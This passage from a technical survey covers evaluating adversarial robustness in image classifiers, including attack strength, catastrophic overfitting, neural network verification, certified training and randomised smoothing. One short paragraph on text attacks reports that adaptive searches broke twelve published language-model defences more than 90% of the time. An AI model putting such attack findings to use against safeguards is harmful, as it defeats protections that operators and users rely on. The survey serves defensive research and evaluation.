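| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 51.98 | 46.74 | 45.91 | 44.36 |
| One step | 75.43 | 94.22 | 1.49 | 1.62 | 0.00 |

The better attack lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy by 2.4 points more than ten steps of PGD do, a modest difference of the same order as the gaps that exact solvers found. The one-step attack is misleading for the other network, because accuracy under it is higher than on clean images but falls to nearly zero under ten steps of PGD.

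Ten-step PGD can be a stronger attack than APGD. On the last checkpoint of the PGD-trained network, accuracy was 39.9% under ten-step PGD and 42.6% under APGD. An evaluator should therefore run several attacks on each image and count the image as robust only if all of them fail.

On the strongest networks, different attacks give much closer results. Robey, Cevher and colleagues tested nine leading RobustBench entries from 2021 to 2023, whose accuracy under the AutoAttack suite ranged from 63.4% to 70.7%. Targeted APGD, one component of the suite, came within 0.15 percentage points of the full suite on every network, even though they ran it for only 30 steps from a single start and the suite uses 100 iterations and five restarts.

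So for networks trained against multi-step attacks, more search with similar methods now finds very little. The simplest explanation is that the attacks are close to the true worst case. But they could also all be missing the same adversarial examples, as they do on the planted points, and we can't tell which is true from the agreement between attacks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The one-step network in the table is an example of catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly collapses partway through training against a one-step attack, while accuracy under that attack stays high.

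The fault is in the inner search, because the fast gradient sign method relies on the loss being nearly linear. Suppose instead that the loss is 4s(1 − s) after a fraction s of the method's single full-length step. The slope at s = 0 is positive, so the attack goes to s = 1, where the loss is 0 again. The maximum, 1, is at s = ½, and PGD with steps a quarter as long would find it. Training then uses only the point s = 1 and does not address the loss at s = ½. The first-order gap at s = 1 is 4, compared with 0 in the two-peak example, so computing one more gradient there would detect the failure.

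Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found a similar shape in a network that had collapsed during training at radius 8/255. Its accuracy under one-step attacks dropped sharply when the step was 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. To detect such bending early, they compute the cosine of the angle between the input gradients before and after the attack's step. Let g be the gradient before the step, H the matrix of second derivatives in the input, v the direction of the step and α its length. For small α,

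1 − cosine ≈ α²‖(Hv)⊥‖² / (2‖g‖²),

where (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv at right angles to g. If the loss is linear, H is zero and the cosine is 1. In one CIFAR-10 run the cosine began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly separated from accuracy under the one-step attack. Teymourian and colleagues interpret the fall as a failure of the inner maximisation.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, also looked at local curvature. For a Euclidean ball of radius r, the best perturbation on the edge points in the direction of the gradient at the perturbed image. An attack can search for it by repeatedly taking the gradient at the current point and moving to the edge of the ball in that direction. They show that this converges if 2r‖H‖/‖g‖ is below 1, that is, if the curvature ‖H‖ is small enough relative to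 the slope ‖g‖.

They also plotted the loss around training images and found that it became roughly convex within a few epochs. Convexity over the whole box would suit an attack that always moves to a corner, although the right corner can still be hard to find, as in Max-Cut. A convex loss cannot rise and then fall along a line, so the loss is unlikely to be convex across the whole step once a network has collapsed.

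The main cause Mehouachi and Jabari propose is a gradient concentrated in a few coordinates. They measure the concentration by (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which is 1 if only one coordinate has a nonzero slope and 3,072 if all the slopes in a CIFAR-10 image have the same size. The sign step moves every coordinate by the full amount in either case. If the measure is 31, the step is at 84 degrees to the gradient, so most of its length is in directions that hardly affect the loss to first order.

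As evidence, they found that one-step training collapsed under the ℓ∞ norm at radius 8/255 but not under the Euclidean norm at radius 32/255. However, that Euclidean ball reaches only 0.13 from the image, whereas the corners of the ℓ∞ box are 1.74 away, so the comparison changes the size of the attack as well as its shape. Their experiments with norms in between are more convincing. Norms closer to ℓ∞ only delayed the collapse, while norms closer to the Euclidean one prevented it but reduced robustness somewhat.

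In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded a collapse by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.

Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a still-robust running average of earlier weights to the collapsed weights. Accuracy under PGD fell by about 70% of its starting value, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level throughout, so monitoring the loss alone would barely reveal the collapse. Weak multi-step attacks also fail to reveal it. With three PGD steps of 2/255, measured accuracy rose to 86%.

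Pan attributes this to very confident predictions, which flatten the loss so that short searches stall. The first-order gap would not reveal the problem then either. Pan therefore checks accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy drops. Combined with a modified one-step method, this prevented collapse in every run and reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The modified method alone collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. Training can thus use a weak attack, as long as the result is checked with a stronger one.

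### When the attack maximises the wrong function

Even a search that finds the maximum loss can miss a misclassification. PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10 ≈ 2.30 means that p is below 0.1, so some other class must be more probable and the prediction is wrong. A loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 means that p is above ½, so the prediction is right. Between these values the prediction can be right or wrong, so the input with the highest loss may be classified correctly while another input with a lower loss is misclassified.

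For instance, suppose p is 0.11 at one point in the box and the other nine classes have about 0.099 each. The loss is 2.21 and the prediction is correct. At another point p is 0.49 and a single wrong class has 0.51, so the prediction is wrong but the loss is 0.71. An attack that maximises the cross-entropy returns the first point over the second, and so fails.

Robey, Cevher and colleagues use a similar example and also give a complete classifier in which this happens. It takes an input (a₁, a₂) and gives its three classes the scores −a₂, −a₁ and a₁. The unmodified input (0, −1) belongs to the first class, and the attacker may move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

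| Input after the attack | Cross-entropy | Scores | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.2) | 0.97 | 0.2, 0, 0 | Right |
| (0.57, −0.43) | 0.92 | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | Wrong |

The first row is the global maximum of the cross-entropy, so an exact max-oracle would return it with a value gap of zero. The developer would then conclude that no misclassification exists.

To avoid this, Robey, Cevher and colleagues propose the Best Targeted Attack (BETA). For each wrong class, it runs gradient ascent on the margin, which is that class's score minus the correct class's score. It then returns the perturbation with the largest margin. A positive margin means the network misclassifies the perturbed image. If the true maximum of every margin is negative, the network is robust on that image.

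In the small classifier each margin is linear, so the search is easy and BETA finds the second row. In a deep network the margins are nonconcave, so BETA corrects the objective but not the search. (An exact solver looks for misclassifications directly, so PGD's misses in the earlier comparisons could come from either error.)

On the PGD-trained ResNet-18, ten steps of BETA lowered accuracy to 43.6%, compared with 46.7% for ten steps of PGD and 45.9% for 40. This suggests that the objective matters, but BETA also used more than twice as many ascent steps as the 40-step attack, because it runs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10. On the nine RobustBench entries, 30 steps of BETA gave accuracies within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack's in about a fifth of the time. Targeted APGD matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine, so BETA's advantage there is mostly that it is simpler.

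Robey, Cevher and colleagues also used BETA as the training attack. The table gives accuracy under APGD in per cent.

| Training attack | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 45.27 | 45.25 |

With ten steps, changing the objective made almost no difference at the best checkpoint. The benefit came later in training, when the PGD-trained network became less robust on test images, which is known as robust overfitting. The BETA paper attributes this decline to the cross-entropy objective. That may be right, but BETA training also searches more per image and takes considerably longer.

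### Attacks on text

Text is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed list, so an attacker of a language model cannot make arbitrarily small changes to it, and stationarity and the first-order gap do not apply directly. The attacker can use gradients with respect to the vectors that represent the tokens to find promising replacements, but has to run the model to see whether a replacement works. When the search stops, the attacker knows only that none of the replacements tried was better. Better searches have found many attacks that earlier ones missed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with stronger searches adapted to each one. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

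## What may be claimed about a model trained against an imperfect attack?

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke defences against which earlier attacks had reported low success rates. Those rates were accurate for the attacks tested, but they don't bound the success rate of a better attack. To get such a bound, a developer needs a method that covers every point in the attacker's box.

### Bounds from both sides

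For a single image, an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss and a verifier gives an upper bound, U. For robust accuracy, attacks give the upper bound, because a successful attack proves that an image is not robust, and verifiers give the lower bound, because a successful verification proves that an image is robust. An attack that fails, or a verifier that runs out of time, does not show whether the image is robust.

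Suppose a developer tests a network on 1,000 images. The network gets 420 of them wrong, either unmodified or under attack. A verifier certifies 350 others, and the remaining 230 stay undecided. Robust accuracy on these images is therefore at least 35% and at most 58%. With attacks alone, the developer would have only the upper bound. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that the robust accuracies researchers usually publish are upper bounds of this kind.

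More computation can narrow the range from either end. A better attack that breaks 50 of the undecided images would lower the upper bound to 53%, and a longer verification run that certifies 100 of them would raise the lower bound to 45%. The lower bound can never correctly exceed the upper bound, so if an attack breaks a certified image, the cause is a bug in the verifier or a rounding error.

This range applies only to the 1,000 images. If they are a random sample and were not used to train or choose the network, sampling error widens the range by about 3 points at each end. Robust accuracy on new images from the same source is then between about 32% and 61%, with 95% confidence.

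### How a verifier covers the whole box

The lead over a wrong class is the correct class's score minus that class's score. An image is robust if every lead stays positive throughout the box. A verifier computes a lower bound on each lead. These bounds also give U, because if the lead over each wrong class i is at least bᵢ throughout the box, the cross-entropy loss there is at most ln(1 + Σ e^(−bᵢ)).

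A network with two hidden neurons and two classes is enough to show the main techniques. Let the perturbation y be between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = max(y, 0), h₂ = max(−y, 0), lead = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂.

The lead equals 1.5 − |y|, so its minimum is 0.5 and the network is robust. Interval bound propagation tries to show this by passing a range of values through each layer:

1. The input is between −1 and 1.
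2. Each hidden neuron is therefore between 0 and 1.
3. The lead is therefore at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5.

This bound is too weak to certify anything. The third step allows both neurons to equal 1, which no single y can achieve. The true worst-case loss is 0.47, and the interval bound is 0.97.

Tracking how each neuron depends on y can tighten the bound. Between −1 and 1, h₁ never exceeds the line (1 + y)/2 and h₂ never exceeds (1 − y)/2. The two lines sum to 1, so the lead is at least 0.5, and this bound is exact. Replacing a bent function with simpler bounds is called a relaxation. In a deep network, the errors of many relaxations rarely cancel as they do here, and the bound is usually too low.

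The other way is to split the problem. If y is at least 0, then h₂ = 0 and interval bounds give a lead of at least 0.5. The same holds if y is at most 0. Together, the two cases certify the image. Branch-and-bound does this systematically:

1. Compute a lower bound on the lead. If it is positive, this case is proved.
2. Otherwise, take the input at which the relaxed network does worst and run the real network on it. If the real network gets it wrong, the image is not robust and the search ends.
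3. Otherwise, choose a ReLU whose input can still have either sign. Split the case into one where that input is positive and one where it is negative, and repeat.

Once the signs of all ReLU inputs are fixed, the network is linear and the bound can be exact, so the method always finishes in principle. A verifier with this property is called complete. But k undecided ReLUs can produce 2^k cases, and exact verification is NP-hard.

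*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a small network whose first bound is −2.7. Splitting once gives bounds of −2.52 and −2.65, and splitting again gives 0.23, 0.24, −0.75 and −2. The two positive bounds prove the property on their branches, and the branch with −2 contains a real counterexample. The method explores the more negative branch first, which lets it skip two of these seven computations. On 552 problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was up to 24.7 times as fast as existing verifiers. The order helps mainly when a counterexample exists, because proving that there is none still requires checking every branch.

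### Network sizes and running times

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that the winner was α,β-CROWN, a program that combines linear relaxations on a graphics processor with branch-and-bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of those problems concerned sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. The table shows the range of networks that the organisers gave the verifiers. The sizes and most of the time limits were the same in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

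| Network | Parameters | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes on average |

Network size alone is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems let the attacker change only one pixel, and the radius for the vision transformers was 1/255, an eighth of the usual radius.

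A certificate also depends on the software being correct. The 2026 organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed program that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. Another entrant, SobolBox, reports some properties as proved after sampling and local search, and its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Rounding can also undermine a certificate, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic while networks run in finite precision. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

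### Certified training

Adversarially trained networks are hard to verify. Certified training addresses this by minimising a computable upper bound U on the worst-case loss, instead of the loss at an attacked image. Computing U with interval bounds takes little more work than running the network twice. A layer with weight matrix W and bias b turns a box with centre c and half-widths r into one with centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then acts on both ends of each range.

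The guarantee from an upper bound U doesn't depend on solving the inner problem. Gradient descent on U may stop at a poor solution, but U at the final weights is still at least the worst-case loss φ. In the two-peak example, the loss at the attacked point fell to 0 while the worst-case loss rose to 5. A valid upper bound would have been at least 5 at those weights.

Training on the interval bound can, however, rule out good networks. If the two-neuron network has an output weight v, the lead is 1.5 − v(h₁ + h₂). The network is robust for any v between 0 and 1.5, but interval bounds certify it only if v is below 0.75. Training therefore pushes v lower than robustness requires. In a real network, such pressure on the weights tends to reduce accuracy on unmodified images.

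Melis and colleagues report that tighter relaxations consistently train worse networks than intervals do, and cite work that attributes this to a less smooth training objective. The best recent methods mix a small amount of the interval loss with adversarial training. This mixture is not an upper bound on φ, so a low training loss does not guarantee robustness. The certificates come from running a complete verifier after training.

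Melis and colleagues' method is one of these. Its adversarial term trains the network to match, on attacked images, the predictions that an adversarially trained teacher makes on clean ones. The table compares the resulting networks with those from the 2026 competition. All figures are percentages. The last column is accuracy under AutoAttack for Melis and colleagues' networks. For the competition networks, it is certified accuracy plus the share of images still undecided after 1,000 seconds.

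| Network | Data and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified (lower bound) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 | 65.08 | 68.39 |
| Competition, standard width | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 72.62 |
| Competition, wide | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 74.61 |
| Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69 | 35.84 | 36.69 |
| Competition, standard width | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 36.83 |
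| Melis and colleagues | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06 | 28.19 | 31.14 |

At 8/255, the bounds give the robust accuracy of these networks to within about one percentage point. At 2/255, the wide network has the lowest certified accuracy of the three, but it could still be the most robust, because verification timed out on 14.33% of its images. Across all six competition networks, 2,994 of 60,000 verifications timed out, and those runs alone took about 35 days of computing.

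Certified accuracy depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares training methods using α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration, because tuning the verifier might favour one method over another.

The loss of clean accuracy can be large. At radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues' teacher has a clean accuracy of 73.55%, almost 20 points above the certified network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is also higher, at 41.99% against 36.69%. They put the teacher's certified accuracy at about zero because the verifier certified none of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each. But even if the verifier could certify 26% of all images in that time, it would fail on all ten about one time in twenty. The teacher may well be more robust than the certified network, but nobody has proved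 it.

On MNIST at radius 0.3, by contrast, the certified network loses only 0.58 points of clean accuracy, and its certified accuracy of 93.98% is slightly above the teacher's 93.83% under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy is an upper bound, so these figures prove that the certified network is more robust than the teacher on this test set.

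Certified accuracy also depends on the architecture. Melis and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for SortNet, a network whose design limits how fast its outputs can change. That is higher than the figure for any ReLU network in their comparison.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids searching the attacker's set by certifying a different classifier. As Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) describe in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, this classifier adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian when the attacker's perturbations have limited Euclidean length.

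Suppose the original network returns class A on a noisy copy of image a with probability p, where each coordinate of the noise has standard deviation σ. Now let the attacker shift the image by δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis testing, the shift lowers this probability most if the region labelled A is a half-space with its boundary at right angles to δ. Even then, the probability after the shift is

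Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above ½ as long as

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

So class A remains the most common answer for every shift up to that length. The argument doesn't depend on the network's shape or require maximising a nonconcave loss. A badly trained network gives a small p and a small radius, but the certificate is still valid.

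The certificate holds only with the stated probability because p has to be estimated by sampling. If the classifier returns A for all of 1,000 noisy copies, then p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25, this certifies a radius of 0.62. If it returns A for all of 100,000 copies, the radius rises to 0.95. The 0.1% chance of error comes from the random noise and applies to each image separately, so we should expect at most one of 1,000 such certificates to be false. A valid certificate covers every perturbation of its image within the radius at once.

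The usual CIFAR-10 box is hard to cover this way because its corners are 1.74 from the centre. Even if all 100,000 copies got the same label, σ would have to be about 0.46 on pixel values that range from 0 to 1, and few networks would still recognise images with that much noise.

The certificate also doesn't cover the original network. That network may misclassify a small set of inputs very close to the image, and if noise rarely lands there, the vote hardly changes. A developer who relies on the certificate has to deploy the vote, which requires many network evaluations per prediction.

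### Optimisation error and generalisation error

In the earlier example, the attacks break 42% of the network's 1,000 test images. If the same attacks break only 15% of its training images, the 27-point difference is generalisation error under those attacks. The 230 undecided test images create a separate uncertainty of up to 23 points, caused by the limits of the attacks and the verifier. A perfect inner search would remove this uncertainty, but the network would still do much worse on new images than on its training images.

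The convergence theorems for max-oracles concern the optimisation of a given objective. If that objective is the average loss over training images, the theorems imply nothing about new images. Montasser and colleagues noted in 2021 that there was no formal guarantee that adversarial training would generalise, even to new attacks by PGD itself.

Given a classifier and a labelled example, a perfect attack oracle either returns a misclassified perturbation or correctly reports that none exists. A simple algorithm using this oracle goes through the training set repeatedly and passes each misclassified perturbation to an online learner, which updates the classifier. The algorithm stops after a full pass in which the oracle finds no misclassified perturbation.

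The number of updates is at most the Littlestone dimension of the set of classifiers, which is the largest number of mistakes that the best online learner can be forced to make. For a cut-off at one of 1,024 positions on a line, the dimension is 10, because each mistake can halve the remaining options. With 1,000 training examples, the algorithm needs at most 11 passes and 11,000 oracle calls. If some classifier in the set is perfectly robust, a training set of size proportional to the dimension divided by ε is enough to ensure, with high probability, a robust error of at most ε on new data.

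For a neural network, the bound is far too weak to be useful. A network with 11 million 32-bit weights has a Littlestone dimension of at most 352 million. If we use that figure and ignore constants, the bound guarantees an error of 10% only with 3.5 billion training images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000. If the cut-off can be any real number, the dimension is infinite, and even a perfect oracle isn't enough in general.

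For an imperfect attacker, Montasser and colleagues prove a narrower result. The learner updates its classifier whenever an attack succeeds, and outputs the first classifier that survives enough consecutive attacks on fresh examples. If the hypothesis class has Littlestone dimension 10, surviving 137 attacks in a row is enough to conclude, with 99% confidence, that this attacker succeeds on at most 5% of new examples. The procedure takes at most 1,507 attacks.

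This guarantee covers only the attacker that the learner trained against, and that attacker must not adapt over time. The theorem also assumes that some classifier in the set defeats this attacker on every example. A weak attacker makes the assumption easier to meet but the conclusion less useful. If the attacker always returns the unmodified image, the theorem guarantees only ordinary accuracy, not robustness.

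A developer can tolerate a stronger attacker by continuing to update the classifier after deployment. If some classifier in the set is perfectly robust, the number of successful attacks is at most the set's Littlestone dimension, whatever method the attacker uses and however often that method changes. However, the developer learns from each of these attacks only after it has succeeded.

Certificates offer another way to handle new inputs. Suppose an attacker may have altered an incoming image by up to 8 levels per colour value. If a verifier proves that the prediction is the same for every image within 8 levels per colour value of the *received* image, the original must also get that prediction, because it is one of those images. The attack therefore hasn't changed the prediction, though the prediction may be wrong for both images.

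### Wording the claim

The table gives wording that each kind of evidence supports, using the numbers from the examples above.

| Evidence | Supported claim |
|---|---|
| Attacks on the test images | "58% of these images withstood the attacks we ran, so robust accuracy on them is at most 58%." |
| A complete verifier on the test images | "We certified 35% of these images against every change of up to 8/255." |
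| Both, on a random sample | "Robust accuracy on new images from this source is between 32% and 61%, with 95% confidence." |
| Randomised smoothing on one image | "With 99.9% confidence, no change of Euclidean length below 0.62 alters the averaged classifier's prediction." |

Adversarial training on its own supports only a claim of robustness to named attacks, and only after the developer has run those attacks on held-out images. The developer can then describe the network as "robust to PGD with 40 steps at radius 8/255", but not simply as "robust". With a certificate, the claim no longer needs to name an attack, but it still has to state the radius and the type of change. The network may behave very differently on images outside the certified set. Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise and use gradient ascent to produce images that look like noise to a person but that a standard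 CIFAR-10 network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. Even the most robust networks they tested accept a far larger variety of images as members of a class than people do, and a certificate for a small box around each test image does not rule this out.
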